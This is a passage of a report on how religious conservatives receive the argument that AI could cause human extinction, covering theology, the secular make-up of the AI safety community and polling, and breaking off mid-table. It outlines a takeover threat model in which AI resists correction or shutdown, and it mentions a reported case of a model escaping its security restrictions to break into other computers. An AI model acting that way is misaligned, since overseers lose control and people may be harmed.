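# Religious conservatives and AI extinction risk: how they receive the argument, and whether to make it in religious terms

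## The extinction argument and the audience in question

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. Most public worry about AI concerns other things, such as lost jobs or deception, and people can take all of those seriously while finding extinction absurd. People who warn of extinction want governments and companies to act, and they need support from well outside the small, mostly secular community where the argument developed. Religious conservatives are a large and politically active part of the US public. Advocates disagree about whether this group will be hard to persuade, and about whether to argue from religious premises at all.

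Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the United States and concerns Christians. Findings about American evangelicals may not hold for Catholics in Poland or Muslims in Indonesia.

### The argument in five premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to develop the argument in the 2000s and 2010s. Versions differ in detail, but most of them need these steps:

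1. Machines can come to outperform humans at nearly everything. The usual word for such a machine is superintelligence: an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task.
2. Such machines may pursue aims that nobody intended. Developers do not write out a modern AI system's aims line by line. They train the system by rewarding outputs they like, and they have no reliable way to check what it has come to aim at.
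3. Humans could lose control of them. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A system that plans better than its overseers would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and perhaps the means.
4. That loss of control could kill everyone. The machine would not have to hate anybody. It might remove humans as an obstacle, or use up the things they need to live.
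5. People can and should prevent it, for example through safety research, through law, or by building such machines slowly or not at all.

Premises 1 to 4 describe what could happen, and an advocate does not need to be certain of any of them. If they are read as forecasts, though, their probabilities multiply. Somebody who gives each of the four an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, ends up with about a 41% chance of extinction. If the same person lowers premise 4 to 5%, because they expect a machine in charge to leave people alive, the total drops below 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show that doubting one premise is enough to make extinction seem unlikely. A pollster who asks only about the conclusion will not learn which premise a listener doubts.

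Unlike the premises before it, premise 5 is partly a claim about what people can do and partly a moral claim. A listener could accept all the earlier premises and still think that nobody can stop the technology, or that the proposed law would be worse than the risk, for example because it gives the government wide powers over computing. Conversely, someone who finds extinction far-fetched may back the same law to protect jobs or children.

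### Who religious conservatives are

In this report, a religious conservative is someone who accepts traditional religious doctrine and holds conservative political views. Orthodox Jews, Muslims, Catholics and Latter-day Saints can all fit this definition. American pollsters most often single out evangelicals, meaning Protestants who stress the Bible's authority, personal conversion and salvation through Christ.

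Pollsters and scholars count evangelicals in different ways. Many pollsters rely on self-description, counting anyone who says yes when asked whether they are a "born-again or evangelical" Christian. Others read out doctrinal statements, for example that the Bible is the highest authority for what the respondent believes, and count only those who agree strongly with every one. Scholars sometimes go by denomination instead. The resulting groups overlap but are not identical. Self-description includes some people who rarely go to church and for whom the word is mostly a matter of upbringing or politics. A belief test excludes many of them and includes others who would never call themselves evangelical. Two polls can therefore report different results for "evangelicals" even if both are accurate.

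Some pollsters avoid the word and report on practising Christians, meaning Christians who attend church regularly and call their faith important. EACH, a group for Christians in the effective altruism movement, used a similar standard in its *Results of a survey of 400 Christians*. It recruited people in the United States and Britain through an online panel and admitted those who identified as Christian and regularly took part in public and private religious activities.

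Secular labels are no more reliable than religious ones. Lifeway (2026), a Southern Baptist publisher with a polling arm, surveyed Americans who claim no religion and concluded that only about half of them hold secular views. Of those surveyed, 29% described themselves as a person of faith and 47% as spiritual.

Researchers can draw firm conclusions about religious conservatives only if they measure both religion and politics in the same respondents. Polls usually measure one or the other, and neither is a reliable proxy for the other. Many Black Protestants in the United States hold beliefs that would pass an evangelical belief test, and most of them vote Democratic, while plenty of Republicans seldom go to church. If a poll finds that Republicans are less supportive than Democrats of a new AI regulator, the cause might be an old distrust of federal agencies that is unrelated to religion.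 Evangelicals also differ from other people in age, region and schooling, so if a poll finds them more worried about AI, the result cannot be attributed to their religion unless the pollster adjusts for such differences.

Three doctrines come up repeatedly in discussions of how this audience might hear the extinction argument. Providence is the doctrine that God sustains the world and directs its course. Surveys tend to measure a narrower idea, divine-control belief, the belief that God and not humanity decides the Earth's future. They often ask whether God would let humans destroy the Earth.

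End-times belief is the belief that the world's final period, foretold in scripture, is under way or near. Christians disagree about the order of events and whether anyone can know the date. Islam and Judaism also have end-times teachings.

The image of God is the biblical teaching, from Genesis 1:26, that humans alone bear God's likeness, and many believers derive human dignity from it. Dorobantu (2022) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* that the verse gives hardly any clue to what the likeness is, and that theologians placed it in the intellect for centuries before many turned, after Darwin, to other readings. These include relational readings, which place the likeness in the human capacity for relationship, and functional ones, which place it in the role God gave humans in the world.

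### How secular the AI safety community is

Much of the early money and many of the early recruits for work on AI extinction risk came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The latest results on religion from the movement's own survey are from 2022, when 3,567 people completed it. Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022* that 79.81% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, much the same as in 2019. About 77% leaned left politically and 2.9% leaned right.

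Those two figures allow a rough guess at how many religious conservatives were in the sample. If religion and politics were unrelated, about one respondent in 170, or some twenty people, would be both right-leaning and outside the non-religious category. Religion and right-leaning politics are probably correlated, so the number may be higher, but it cannot exceed the hundred or so respondents who leaned right.

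A breakdown by faith is available only from an older wave, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, in which 1,883 respondents were non-religious, 209 Christian, 79 Buddhist, 41 Jewish and 7 Muslim. Christians made up about 9% of the sample, enough to sustain a group like EACH. With so few Muslims, any outreach to mosques would have had to start from a very small base.

By comparison, 28% of American adults are secular, according to the polling organisation PRRI's latest census of religion, as reported by The Secular Vote in *Three key facts about the secular adult population* (2026). The gap between 80% and 28% is only approximate, because effective altruists live in many countries and the two surveys separate secular from religious people differently. Lifeway's result is another reason for caution, because a respondent without a religion may still hold religious beliefs. Pew Research Center's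 Religious Landscape Study of February 2025 found that most American adults believe in God or a universal spirit and in a human soul. Even allowing generously for these problems, the effective altruism community is far more secular than the United States, the country whose politics it most wants to influence.

Effective altruists are an imperfect stand-in for people who work on AI safety, because many of them care more about other causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) found that highly engaged members rated AI risks higher than less engaged members did, while the less engaged put more weight on climate change, global health and poverty. In 2024 AE Studio, an organisation that does research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about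 250 effective altruists who did not do such research. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative, while around 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists identified as progressive to some extent. On a questionnaire about moral values, both groups gave little weight to traditionalism. Almost all the respondents volunteered through posts on two of the community's own web forums, so the percentages are rough, but the sample would have to be extremely unrepresentative to hide a sizeable conservative minority.

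The community's make-up helps explain why its members usually make the argument in terms of probabilities and expected value, and why few of them could speak to a congregation as one of its own. It does not show that religious conservatives heard the argument and rejected it. In the discussion beneath the 2022 results, a member of the survey team suggested that the political skew came from exposure, since about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. Another participant added that a lopsided group tends to stay lopsided because people prefer places where some of the others are like them. Either mechanism could produce a secular, left-leaning movement even if its ideas appealed equally to everyone.

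### Three claims inside "a hard audience"

One commenter in the same discussion took the pessimistic view. They would welcome Christian conservatives giving their charitable money more effectively, but predicted that "it will never ever happen under the aegis of EA". Another commenter, writing about AI rather than donations, was more optimistic, guessing that religious conservatives might be more sceptical than average of AI and of big technology companies. This commenter also disputed the common idea that conservatives have little interest in the movement's causes because they care mainly about family, tribe and nation. Whether or not that idea holds for other causes, an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including conservatives' own families, tribes and nations.

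Neither commenter had data on how religious conservatives respond to the extinction argument, and they were not quite talking about the same thing. "Religious conservatives are a hard audience" can mean at least three things:

- They are less worried than other people about AI in general.
- They are less willing to believe that AI could cause human extinction.
- They are less willing to support action to prevent it, such as regulation, a treaty or a pause in development.

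Each of these could be true while the others are false. A churchgoer may fear what chatbots do to her children, reject extinction as something God would not allow, and still want strict rules on AI companies. She would be a hard audience only on the second count. A libertarian Baptist engineer who accepts premises 1 to 4 but opposes every law that might follow would be a hard audience only on the third. An advocate would need to say different things to these two people.

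Even people who know the subject can easily confuse general worry about AI with belief in extinction. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compared the American public in 2024 with readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that regularly discusses AI extinction risk. The blog's readers appeared less concerned about AI than the public, but the two groups had answered different questions. The General Social Survey asked whether people worried that AI would take over many jobs, while the blog's readers were asked about existential risk, meaning a threat of extinction or permanent ruin for humanity. A comparison between evangelicals and everyone else can go wrong in the same way if one poll asks about jobs and the other about extinction.

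Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, some more than others. Doctrine can show which of the five premises a believer could consistently accept or reject, but not what believers think, because churchgoers often do not know or do not follow their church's official teaching. Opinion polls measure what believers think and can in principle test all three claims, if the questions ask about worry, belief and support for action separately and the sample includes enough people who are both religious and conservative.

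Studies of divine-control and end-times belief test whether a particular doctrine is associated with lower concern about a threat. They are most relevant to belief in extinction and support for action. They usually find correlations, though, and a correlation between expecting the end times and opposing a policy may come from party loyalty. Experiments with messages address this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts. A good experiment can show that one wording or speaker changes opinion more than another, but that doesn't establish whether the change lasts beyond the questionnaire or whether a result about another issue would apply to AI.

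Statements by churches and other religious bodies show what leaders are willing to say in public, and so what an advocate could quote to their members, though members may ignore the statements. Records of outreach to churches and mosques come closest to the situation advocates care about, in which somebody makes the argument to a congregation. Such records can show that a pastor agreed to a meeting or signed a letter. They cannot show how many people changed their minds unless somebody also surveyed the congregation before and after, along with a similar congregation that had not heard the argument.

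## What religious doctrine implies about human extinction

People who reject the extinction argument on religious grounds usually reject one of its premises, and which one depends on the doctrine they have in mind. These doctrines differ in authority. Churches formally teach some of them in creeds and catechisms. Others are conclusions that individual theologians draw, or things that churchgoers believe whether or not any church teaches them. Catholics, for example, are expected to accept the Nicene Creed but can disagree with an individual theologian.

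Believers can use most of the relevant doctrines to support either side of the argument. The numbers in the table stand for the five premises: superhuman machines (1), unintended aims (2), loss of control (3), the death of everyone (4), and the possibility and duty of prevention (5).

| Doctrine | Premises | Reading that counts against the argument | Reading that counts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
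| Only God gives souls | 1, 2 | A machine cannot think, so it cannot outdo humans | A machine has no conscience to restrain it |
| Morality is objective | 2 | A capable machine would find the right values | Humans know right from wrong and still do wrong |
| Providence and God's promises | 4 | God will not let humanity die out | God usually protects people through other people's care |
| Image of God | 4, 5 | God will not abandon the creatures that bear his likeness | To destroy those creatures would be a terrible wrong |
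| End-times belief | 5 | Scripture foretells the end, and nobody can prevent it | Nobody knows the date, and believers have duties until then |
| Human sinfulness | 2, 5 | Sinful officials would abuse power over computing | Sinful developers will build reckless machines |
| Dominion and stewardship | 5 | God told humans to subdue the earth, which includes inventing things | Humans answer to God for what they do with the earth |

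### Souls and machine intelligence

When Turing (1950) listed objections to the idea that a machine could think, he began with the "theological objection." It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. Anyone who accepts this argument seems to have grounds for rejecting premise 1.

Turing accepted no part of the objection, but he replied in theological terms. He argued that it limits God's omnipotence, since God could give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, and would presumably do so only if the elephant also had a brain good enough to serve it. He thought the same was true of a machine. People who build one would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, because both only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing then admitted that theological arguments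 did not impress him much, whatever they supported, and recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted Joshua and the Psalms against Copernicus. Most later readers thought he had won easily, but Bringsjord (2010) argued in *God, souls, and Turing* that the objection is much stronger than its reputation.

Catholic teaching holds that God creates each human soul directly, which leaves open whether he might create one for a machine. A blog essay, *Religious People Shouldn't Deny AI Consciousness*, argues that the soul's immateriality alone doesn't rule out a computer giving rise to a mind, because people who believe in immaterial souls already accept that brains give rise to minds without being minds themselves. The essay cites Brian Cutter, a Catholic philosopher who believes in souls and has defended the idea that an AI could have one. A reader objected that on the usual religious view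 the brain doesn't produce the mind, and the soul instead comes down to inhabit the body and uses the brain as its interface. On that view, whether an AI could have a soul depends on where God chooses to put souls, as it did for Turing.

The extinction argument does not depend on whether a machine can be conscious. Superintelligence is defined by performance. A chess program beats a grandmaster whether or not it has an inner life, and a virus kills people without thinking. To be dangerous in the way premises 2 to 4 describe, a machine needs only the ability to plan and act effectively and an aim that conflicts with human survival. Wohlever Sánchez writes in *Christianity & Existential Risk* that a Christian may well doubt that an artificial superintelligence could be conscious, but that a rogue AI could be dangerous anyway.

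Some believers already hold both views. Tim Groves, a deacon in a small denomination called the Church of God, a Worldwide Association, wrote Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* for lay readers. He thinks that human intelligence depends on a spirit from God, and that AI will therefore never replace it. He also thinks that AI could go rogue, and that in the wrong hands it could kill millions. He mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its models had got past its security restrictions and broken into another company's computers, which is alarming whatever one believes about the soul. Groves adds that a machine cannot develop a conscience. This strengthens premise 2, because it removes one reason to expect a powerful machine to behave well.

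### God's promises and premise 4

The more serious obstacle is the belief that God has promised to keep humanity alive. God resolves after the flood never again to strike down every living creature (Genesis 8:21–22), and he promises that no flood will again destroy all life (Genesis 9:11). Christians who recite the Nicene Creed profess that Christ will return to judge "the living and the dead", which implies that humanity will not have died out before then.

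Groves is certain of this conclusion. He cites Matthew 24:21–22, where Jesus warns of a tribulation that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short, and infers that Christ will step in when humanity comes to the brink of extinction. He therefore thinks prophecy guarantees that AI will not destroy humanity. Patheos' *Does God Place Limits on Artificial Intelligence?* includes a version of this argument by Richard Robbins, a Latter-day Saint. Robbins also denies premise 3, arguing that a creation of mankind will never overcome its creator and that God could always cut the power. He is hardly typical, since he also thinks the Moon landings were faked, but many people who don't share that belief could agree with him about God's plan.

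The Genesis passage that people quote for reassurance does not explicitly promise that God will stop humans from causing their own extinction. Genesis 9:11 rules out another flood. Genesis 8:21 is broader, but there God limits what he himself will do, and it takes a further step to conclude that he will stop humans from doing it. A few verses later, in Genesis 9:5–6, he tells Noah's family that he will hold humans to account for human blood because he made them in his image, so the passage also gives humans a duty to protect life.

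The most careful reply to "God won't allow it" comes from the philosopher Stefan Riedener. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021) starts from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who still shapes much Catholic thought, and uses road accidents as an example. Even if every accident accords with God's will, Christians still stop at red lights and check their brakes. Their faith may console them, but humans cannot understand God's reasons, so those reasons don't excuse anybody from taking care. Riedener also argues that if all the misery in history is compatible with providence, extinction must at least be possible. He considers God's promise after the flood but finds it outweighed by the many passages that depict a grim end, including Revelation 20, where the nations gather for war just before earth and heaven vanish.

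His use of Revelation 20 is shaky because in verse 9 fire from heaven destroys the armies, so God, not the combatants, ends that war. The road analogy is also imperfect, since nobody claims that God promised there would be no car crashes, whereas Groves claims that God made a specific promise about humanity. But even a specific promise need not make effort pointless. In Acts 27 an angel tells Paul that everyone on his ship will survive a storm, yet when the sailors try to escape in the ship's boat, Paul warns that the others cannot be saved unless the sailors stay aboard. The Westminster Confession of 1646, still a doctrinal standard for many Presbyterians, teaches that God ordinarily works through means, that is, natural causes and human actions. Official doctrine of this kind supports the belief that God governs everything, but it does not support neglecting precautions such as checking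 the brakes.

### A priest's case that humanity could fail

Peter Wyg, a Catholic priest with a background in electronic engineering, went further and questioned the promise itself in *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future* (2022). He wrote the essay for a Catholic publication and later shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum while working on a doctorate in theology.

His argument begins with the atomic bomb. Before 1945 no generation could do much about humanity's long-term survival, so it was reasonable to trust God with it. Now humans can destroy themselves with nuclear weapons, and perhaps with engineered pandemics or AI. Wyg wants theology to take account of this power, which was unthinkable when the Church formed its doctrines. He appeals to John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal, who held that doctrine can develop authentically as long as its principles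 continue.

He next argues that God has not fixed the date of the end. He follows the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and his collaborators, who hold that the timing of Christ's return depends partly on what humans do. Several early Christian writers thought so too. Justin Martyr wrote that God was delaying the world's destruction for the sake of the Christians in it, and Tertullian prayed for the delay to continue.

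An individual can fail to become what God made them to be. Even Augustine, who thought that perseverance in faith was entirely a gift from God, held that a person who falls away does so through his own fault. Wyg's central step is to extend this freedom to fail from the individual to the whole species. On this view, humanity is like a young believer who has a vocation but can squander it. If humanity destroyed itself, the extinction would be "humanly, not divinely, caused". Christians have no grounds to presume that Christ would return at that moment to make the end of humanity coincide with the end of history.

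One commenter, a former Catholic, thought Christian doctrine ruled out human extinction. In the creeds, Christ will judge the living. Paul expects some believers to be alive when Christ returns, and Christ promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. On this reading, humanity's survival follows from core Christian beliefs, and a faith that gave it up would no longer be Christianity.

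Another commenter suggested that prophecy and effort are compatible. A person can be certain of finishing a comment and still have to write it, and people might likewise be certain that humanity will survive because they will work to make it survive. The critic replied that this leaves God with nothing to do. In Christian teaching God acts in the world continually, and the critic quoted the Catechism of the Catholic Church, which says he sustains creatures "at every moment". The critic also complained that too many effective altruists see a problem of messaging and outreach where there is a fundamental philosophical disagreement.

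Wyg answered that believers have long lived with this tension, and that people of profound faith still look both ways before crossing the road. Theologians have proposed many ways to reconcile providence with an individual's freedom to fail, and he was optimistic that they could do the same for the species. The critic now called the difficulty more scriptural than philosophical. Theologians have to explain how individuals can be lost because Scripture teaches that some will be, the critic argued, but it never teaches that humanity might die out before Christ returns, and several passages seem to rule that out.

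The critic's reading of the texts seems stronger. Wyg's analogy shows that a species could in principle fail as a person can, but it cannot show that God has left this particular failure possible. A flexible date for Christ's return does not help much either, because even if humans can hasten or delay his return, it does not follow that they can die out before it.

Someone who likes Wyg's conclusion may still object to his argument for it. An Anglican commenter praised the essay but objected strongly to Newman's theory of development and advised arguing from scripture. Wyg replied that a Catholic theological audience, especially a conservative one, is hard to persuade of anything new, and that Newman provides a generally accepted framework for accepting new ideas. An evangelical would probably agree with the Anglican.

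### Brennan's objection to Christian longtermism

If the critic is right, winning over a believer who trusts the promise would require changing the argument itself, not just its wording. Ozy Brennan, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism who claims only a dubious sort of Protestantism, reached a similar view in *Christians and effective altruism*, a review of *All the Lives You Can Change*, a book that introduces Christians to the movement. The book recommends longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is one of our main moral priorities, and its practical conclusions are close to those of secular effective altruists. Brennan found the similarity suspicious because Christians and atheists disagree about facts that ought to affect the conclusions.

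Brennan picks out three beliefs behind the usual case for AI safety: that it is extremely hard to give an AI safe aims, that failure could kill everyone, and that this would destroy all value in the universe (or much of it, if AIs are sentient). A Christian has reason to doubt each one. Almost all Christians believe that morality is an objective fact about the universe, which should make the right aims easier to distinguish from the many wrong ones. They also think they know how history ends, and they don't expect it to end with a machine-made plague. For them, the end of the present world begins a new one of infinite goodness.

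This last claim is the weakest of the three. A reader of Brennan's replied that objective morality might not be easy for a machine to recognise, especially when AI projects run on secular assumptions and many of the researchers have a faulty moral sense themselves. A simpler reply is that, in Christian doctrine, humans have a conscience and sin anyway, and the devil presumably knows what God wants but opposes it. A machine could likewise represent the moral law accurately and pursue something else.

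The other two doubts are harder to dismiss. *All the Lives You Can Change* argues that God may save humanity through human action, as he used both Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery, so a Christian may feel called to prevent an extinction that she trusts will never happen. Brennan asks what difference this Christian's work would make. If God will certainly prevent extinction, her work doesn't change the probability of it. If the work is worth doing anyway because God may have chosen her as his instrument, any other job might be worth doing for the same reason, and effective altruists lose their method for comparing good causes. Brennan also notes that the book gives evangelism less weight, partly because it sees conversion as largely God's work. But by the book's own reasoning, God might have chosen somebody as his instrument for conversion too, and a given person's salvation is much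 less certain than humanity's survival.

Brennan expects a consistent Christian longtermism to care more about making the future good than about whether humanity survives. For AI, that would mean worrying that bad values will become permanent or that humans will gradually lose influence over their own affairs. It might also mean preserving the global church, one of the world's longest-lasting institutions.

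The objection is strong against Christians who, like effective altruists, estimate how much difference each option makes. Most churchgoers do not reason that way about duties, which they can feel bound by even when told the danger will not come. The claim of zero effect also has a flaw, which Brennan points out. God might prevent extinction by some terrible means, such as letting civilisation collapse before anyone can build the fatal pathogen, and human efforts would then affect how much people suffered before they were rescued.

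### Nuclear war and disasters that leave survivors

Wohlever Sánchez argues that since Christians cared about preventing nuclear war, they have reason to care about AI too, unless it differs in some relevant way. He adds that if God's control made it pointless to prevent disasters, it would also be pointless to relieve poverty, which the Bible plainly commands.

The nuclear comparison is a good argument against the conclusion that believers may leave a danger to God. Christian peace campaigners wanted disarmament, while Christian supporters of deterrence wanted enough missiles to keep the Soviet Union from firing first. Both groups thought humans had to act. In their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the US Catholic bishops wrote that their generation had the power virtually to destroy God's creation.

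But the comparison doesn't establish premise 4. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave others alive, so a Christian could dread it while remaining certain that humanity would survive. Brennan also applies the argument about God's plan to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone had to argue that they were dangerous, whereas the case for AI extinction still rests mostly on forecasts. So a listener may accept everything Wohlever Sánchez says about providence and still find the AI story far-fetched.

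The theological dispute over extinction does not apply to disasters that leave some people alive. The flood story has eight survivors. A promise that some people will be alive when Christ returns sets no minimum number, and with about eight billion people on Earth, a catastrophe that spared a million would kill more than 99.98% of them. God did not prevent the Black Death. One of Brennan's readers said that what would cause extinction if atheism were true would instead cause an especially harsh tribulation before God's victory, and that people can and should resist it.

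An advocate could therefore weaken premise 4 from "everyone" to "most people" and keep nearly all of the practical case. The change would barely weaken the argument for a pastor worried about his congregation and their grandchildren, though it would weaken it somewhat for secular longtermists, because much of their concern is for the enormous number of people who would never be born after an extinction.

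### The end times and premise 5

End-times belief covers several beliefs with different consequences. Some people think the end is so near that long-term plans are a waste of effort. Others think scripture foretells certain disasters that nobody can stop, or they look forward to the end because it brings Christ back. Any of these beliefs could weaken support for prevention, though it would take survey data to show whether they do. Revelation 13 also describes a ruler with authority over every nation, and a Christian who expects him to appear soon may see an international AI treaty as a step toward his rule.

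Believing in the Second Coming does not automatically lead to any of this. In Mark 13:32 Jesus tells his disciples that only the Father knows the day or the hour, so a Christian cannot safely assume it will come next year. Wyg notes that once the first Christians realised Christ was not coming back soon, they saw that the church had a long future of service ahead.

Revelation 13 can also turn people against AI. It describes a speaking image that has people killed for refusing to worship it, and those who look for modern technology in prophecy could easily see AI in it. The reader of Brennan's who spoke of resisting the tribulation views superintelligent AI as a potential Antichrist and suspects that demons have possessed some existing chatbots. This reader would presumably support strict limits on AI, though for reasons most safety researchers would find hard to understand.

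How advocates describe the future also matters. The same priest, writing later under his full name, published *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future* (Wygnanski, 2024). The article draws on Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who warned against confusing hope in God's kingdom with hope in a future world that humanity could perfect for itself. An advocate who promises that safe AI will abolish death and fill the galaxy with happy minds is offering what Ratzinger warned about. Wygnanski thinks that hope in Christ can instead motivate love for future generations and the sacrifices needed to protect them.

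Some lay resistance to premise 5 has little to do with the end times. In his Patheos article, Robbins accuses a small group of powerful people of spreading fear of AI, as he believes they did with climate change and disease, so that the public will give up its freedom. He grants that AI can do a lot of damage but objects to giving anybody the power to prevent it, and his objection probably doesn't depend on his reading of Isaiah.

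### Doctrines that support the argument

Riedener offers three reasons why a Christian should regard human-caused extinction as gravely wrong. The first comes from natural law, Aquinas's view that people can discern God's purposes in the inclinations he gave them. One such inclination is to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity has a duty to continue, and extinction would be a complete and irreversible failure to fulfil it. The second is pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. If humanity died out because of a technology it wrongly thought it could control, it would have overestimated its powers and taken a decision over life and death that belongs to God. The third is that humans are the most valuable creatures in the physical world, because no other physical creature bears God's image.

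Riedener derives a strict duty of care from these ideas. Aquinas held that somebody who kills by accident, without having taken due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. If reducing extinction risk is a matter of not killing through carelessness, then giving to charity does not excuse Christians from it, just as it does not excuse a donor who drives drunk. The duty does not depend on calculations about trillions of future people, which makes it easier to explain in a church than the usual longtermist argument. The duty has limits, since a Christian may not lie, steal or kill to reduce the risk.

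Riedener's arguments do not apply straightforwardly to AI, because he concentrates on cases in which humanity dies out before another intelligence supersedes it. He leaves open what to think if humans turned themselves into an AI. If the image of God lies in the intellect, as Aquinas held, a superintelligence might bear it too, and human extinction would seem a less complete loss. An advocate who wants to argue that nothing could replace humanity has a stronger case with the relational or functional readings of the image.

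Older biblical themes can also either support the argument or weaken it. In Genesis 11 the builders of Babel want a tower that reaches heaven and a name for themselves, and readers can easily see an AI company in them. But God stops the builders before they finish, so a listener who already trusts him to intervene may be reassured. The Bible's attacks on idols fit the danger of trusting or obeying a machine that humans have made. But Psalm 115 mocks idols for having mouths that cannot speak and hands that cannot feel, and this powerlessness is the opposite of premise 3.

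Sin and stewardship support the argument more directly. A Christian who believes that everyone is prone to greed and self-deception can easily believe that companies racing for profit would cut corners. The same belief is also a reason to distrust regulators, so it favours rules that spread power over rules that concentrate it. Stewardship rests on Genesis 2:15, where God puts the man in the garden to till it and keep it. Christians usually apply it to land and animals, and Wohlever Sánchez applies it to climate change. Applying it to AI requires the further premise that people are responsible for what they make as well as for what God gave them.

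Judaism and Islam have close parallels. The Mishnah, the early rabbinic law code, compares taking one life to destroying a whole world, and Quran 5:32 compares killing one person unjustly to killing all mankind. The Talmud warns against relying on miracles. In a well-known hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or deeds), a man asks whether he should tie up his camel or trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to do both. In another, Muhammad tells a believer holding a palm seedling when the Last Hour comes to plant it if he can. These texts are about ordinary prudence and duty, so a rabbi or imam would still have to argue that they apply to AI.

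## What polls show about religion and fear of AI

Believers can use most of these doctrines to support or reject the extinction argument, so doctrine alone cannot predict how a congregation will respond to it. Polls should be a better guide, but few pollsters have asked anyone about extinction, and it is hard to find one who published the answers by religion. Pollsters have asked American Christians about AI fairly often since 2023, but mostly about AI in general or its possible effects on their faith.

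### Worry about AI in general

The most useful figures come from Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*. Barna, a polling firm that specialises in American Christianity, surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. Among practising Christians, 57% said that AI is a threat, the same share as among all adults. On this measure, practising Christians are about as worried as other Americans.

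Practising Christians are more hopeful about AI than adults overall, though. 62% said AI was making the world a better place, compared with 53% of all adults, and 66% said it was improving their own lives, 13 points above the national figure. If 57% call AI a threat and 66% say it improves their lives, at least 23% must believe both.

Barna scored people separately on how much opportunity and how much risk they see in AI. It rated 19% of practising Christians high on both, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Daniel Copeland, who runs Barna's research, concluded that people who are more religiously engaged are more likely to see AI as both promising and problematic. But 20% of Millennials and only 2% of Boomers scored high on both, and Barna concedes that age and familiarity with AI may matter as much as religion.

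Pastors were more worried than their members. About 72% of pastors called AI a threat and 79% called it biased. Their worry could help an advocate who hopes to reach a church through its pastor, if it is about extinction. But the statement "AI is a threat" doesn't specify what AI threatens, so a pastor could agree with it because of deepfakes, unemployment or plagiarised sermons.

An earlier survey found frequent Bible readers slightly more pessimistic about AI than the public. The American Bible Society asked about 2,500 people about AI for its 2024 report on Bible reading, and Christianity Today (2024) reported that only a quarter of them felt optimistic about the technology's impact. The Society uses the term "Scripture engaged" for, roughly, people who read the Bible often and let it guide their choices. According to The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more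 skeptical of AI than general public*, this group's average agreement that the bad results of AI may outweigh the good was 3.4, compared with 3.1 for the full sample. The Scripture engaged were also slightly more likely to expect unemployment, at 3.7 compared with 3.5.

These differences are small, and it is hard to say why the practising Christians Barna surveyed were more hopeful than average by late 2025. They may have come to like AI more as they used it, or the two organisations may have asked different people different questions.

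Religious Americans now use AI more than secular ones. In July 2026 Marquette Law School asked about 1,075 adults which AI apps they had used in the past month. Among born-again Protestants, 27% said they did not use AI, compared with 46% of people with no religion. An essay in Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, describes evangelicals as among the American groups most enthusiastic about AI, and cites surveys in which people who attend church more than once a week are the most likely to have a great deal of confidence in it.

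If that is right, it is doubtful that religious conservatives, or at least evangelicals, are unusually suspicious of AI. But people can use AI and still fear where it leads, as many AI researchers do.

### Worry about what AI will do to faith

More people express concern when the question is about Christianity itself. For *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, Lifeway Research conducted an online survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attended services at least once a month. Between 2 and 7 September 2025, 61% of them agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", about half of those strongly.

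Lifeway uses a belief test to identify evangelicals. A respondent must strongly agree with all of these:

- The Bible is the highest authority for what they believe.
- It is very important to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus as their saviour.
- Only Jesus's death on the cross could remove the penalty of their sin.
- Only those who trust in Jesus alone receive eternal salvation.

Among churchgoers who passed this test, 67% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of those who did not. This sizeable gap is between two groups of churchgoers. Lifeway interviewed no secular people, and the question would suit them poorly, since an atheist might welcome AI weakening Christianity.

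Barna based *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* on the same two surveys as its other article. It found that 83% of practising Christians worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, compared with 74% of all adults and 94% of pastors. Nearly three-quarters of practising Christians feared that people would lose their faith because of AI, and 65% worried that it would begin to act as a replacement for God. Yet 48% of them said they would trust AI with their own spiritual growth, compared with 12% of pastors.

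None of this is much evidence of how religious people view extinction risk. A Baptist who fears that a chatbot will teach her son bad theology might want a more capable AI, because it would make fewer theological mistakes. But she already believes that a machine can influence people in ways its makers didn't intend, and someone explaining premise 2 to her could start with that belief.

Lifeway also asked churchgoers whether they would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, a rough measure of interest in outreach. They were evenly split, with 42% agreeing and 43% disagreeing. About half of those under 50 agreed, compared with a third of those aged 65 or over. Lifeway reported no significant difference between those with and without evangelical beliefs.

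### Belief in extinction

Four of these pollsters' surveys came closest to the extinction argument. YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos each asked about AI and humanity in 2023. YouGov returned to the subject in *The Rapture* (2025), a survey about the end of the world, and in a survey about technology conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
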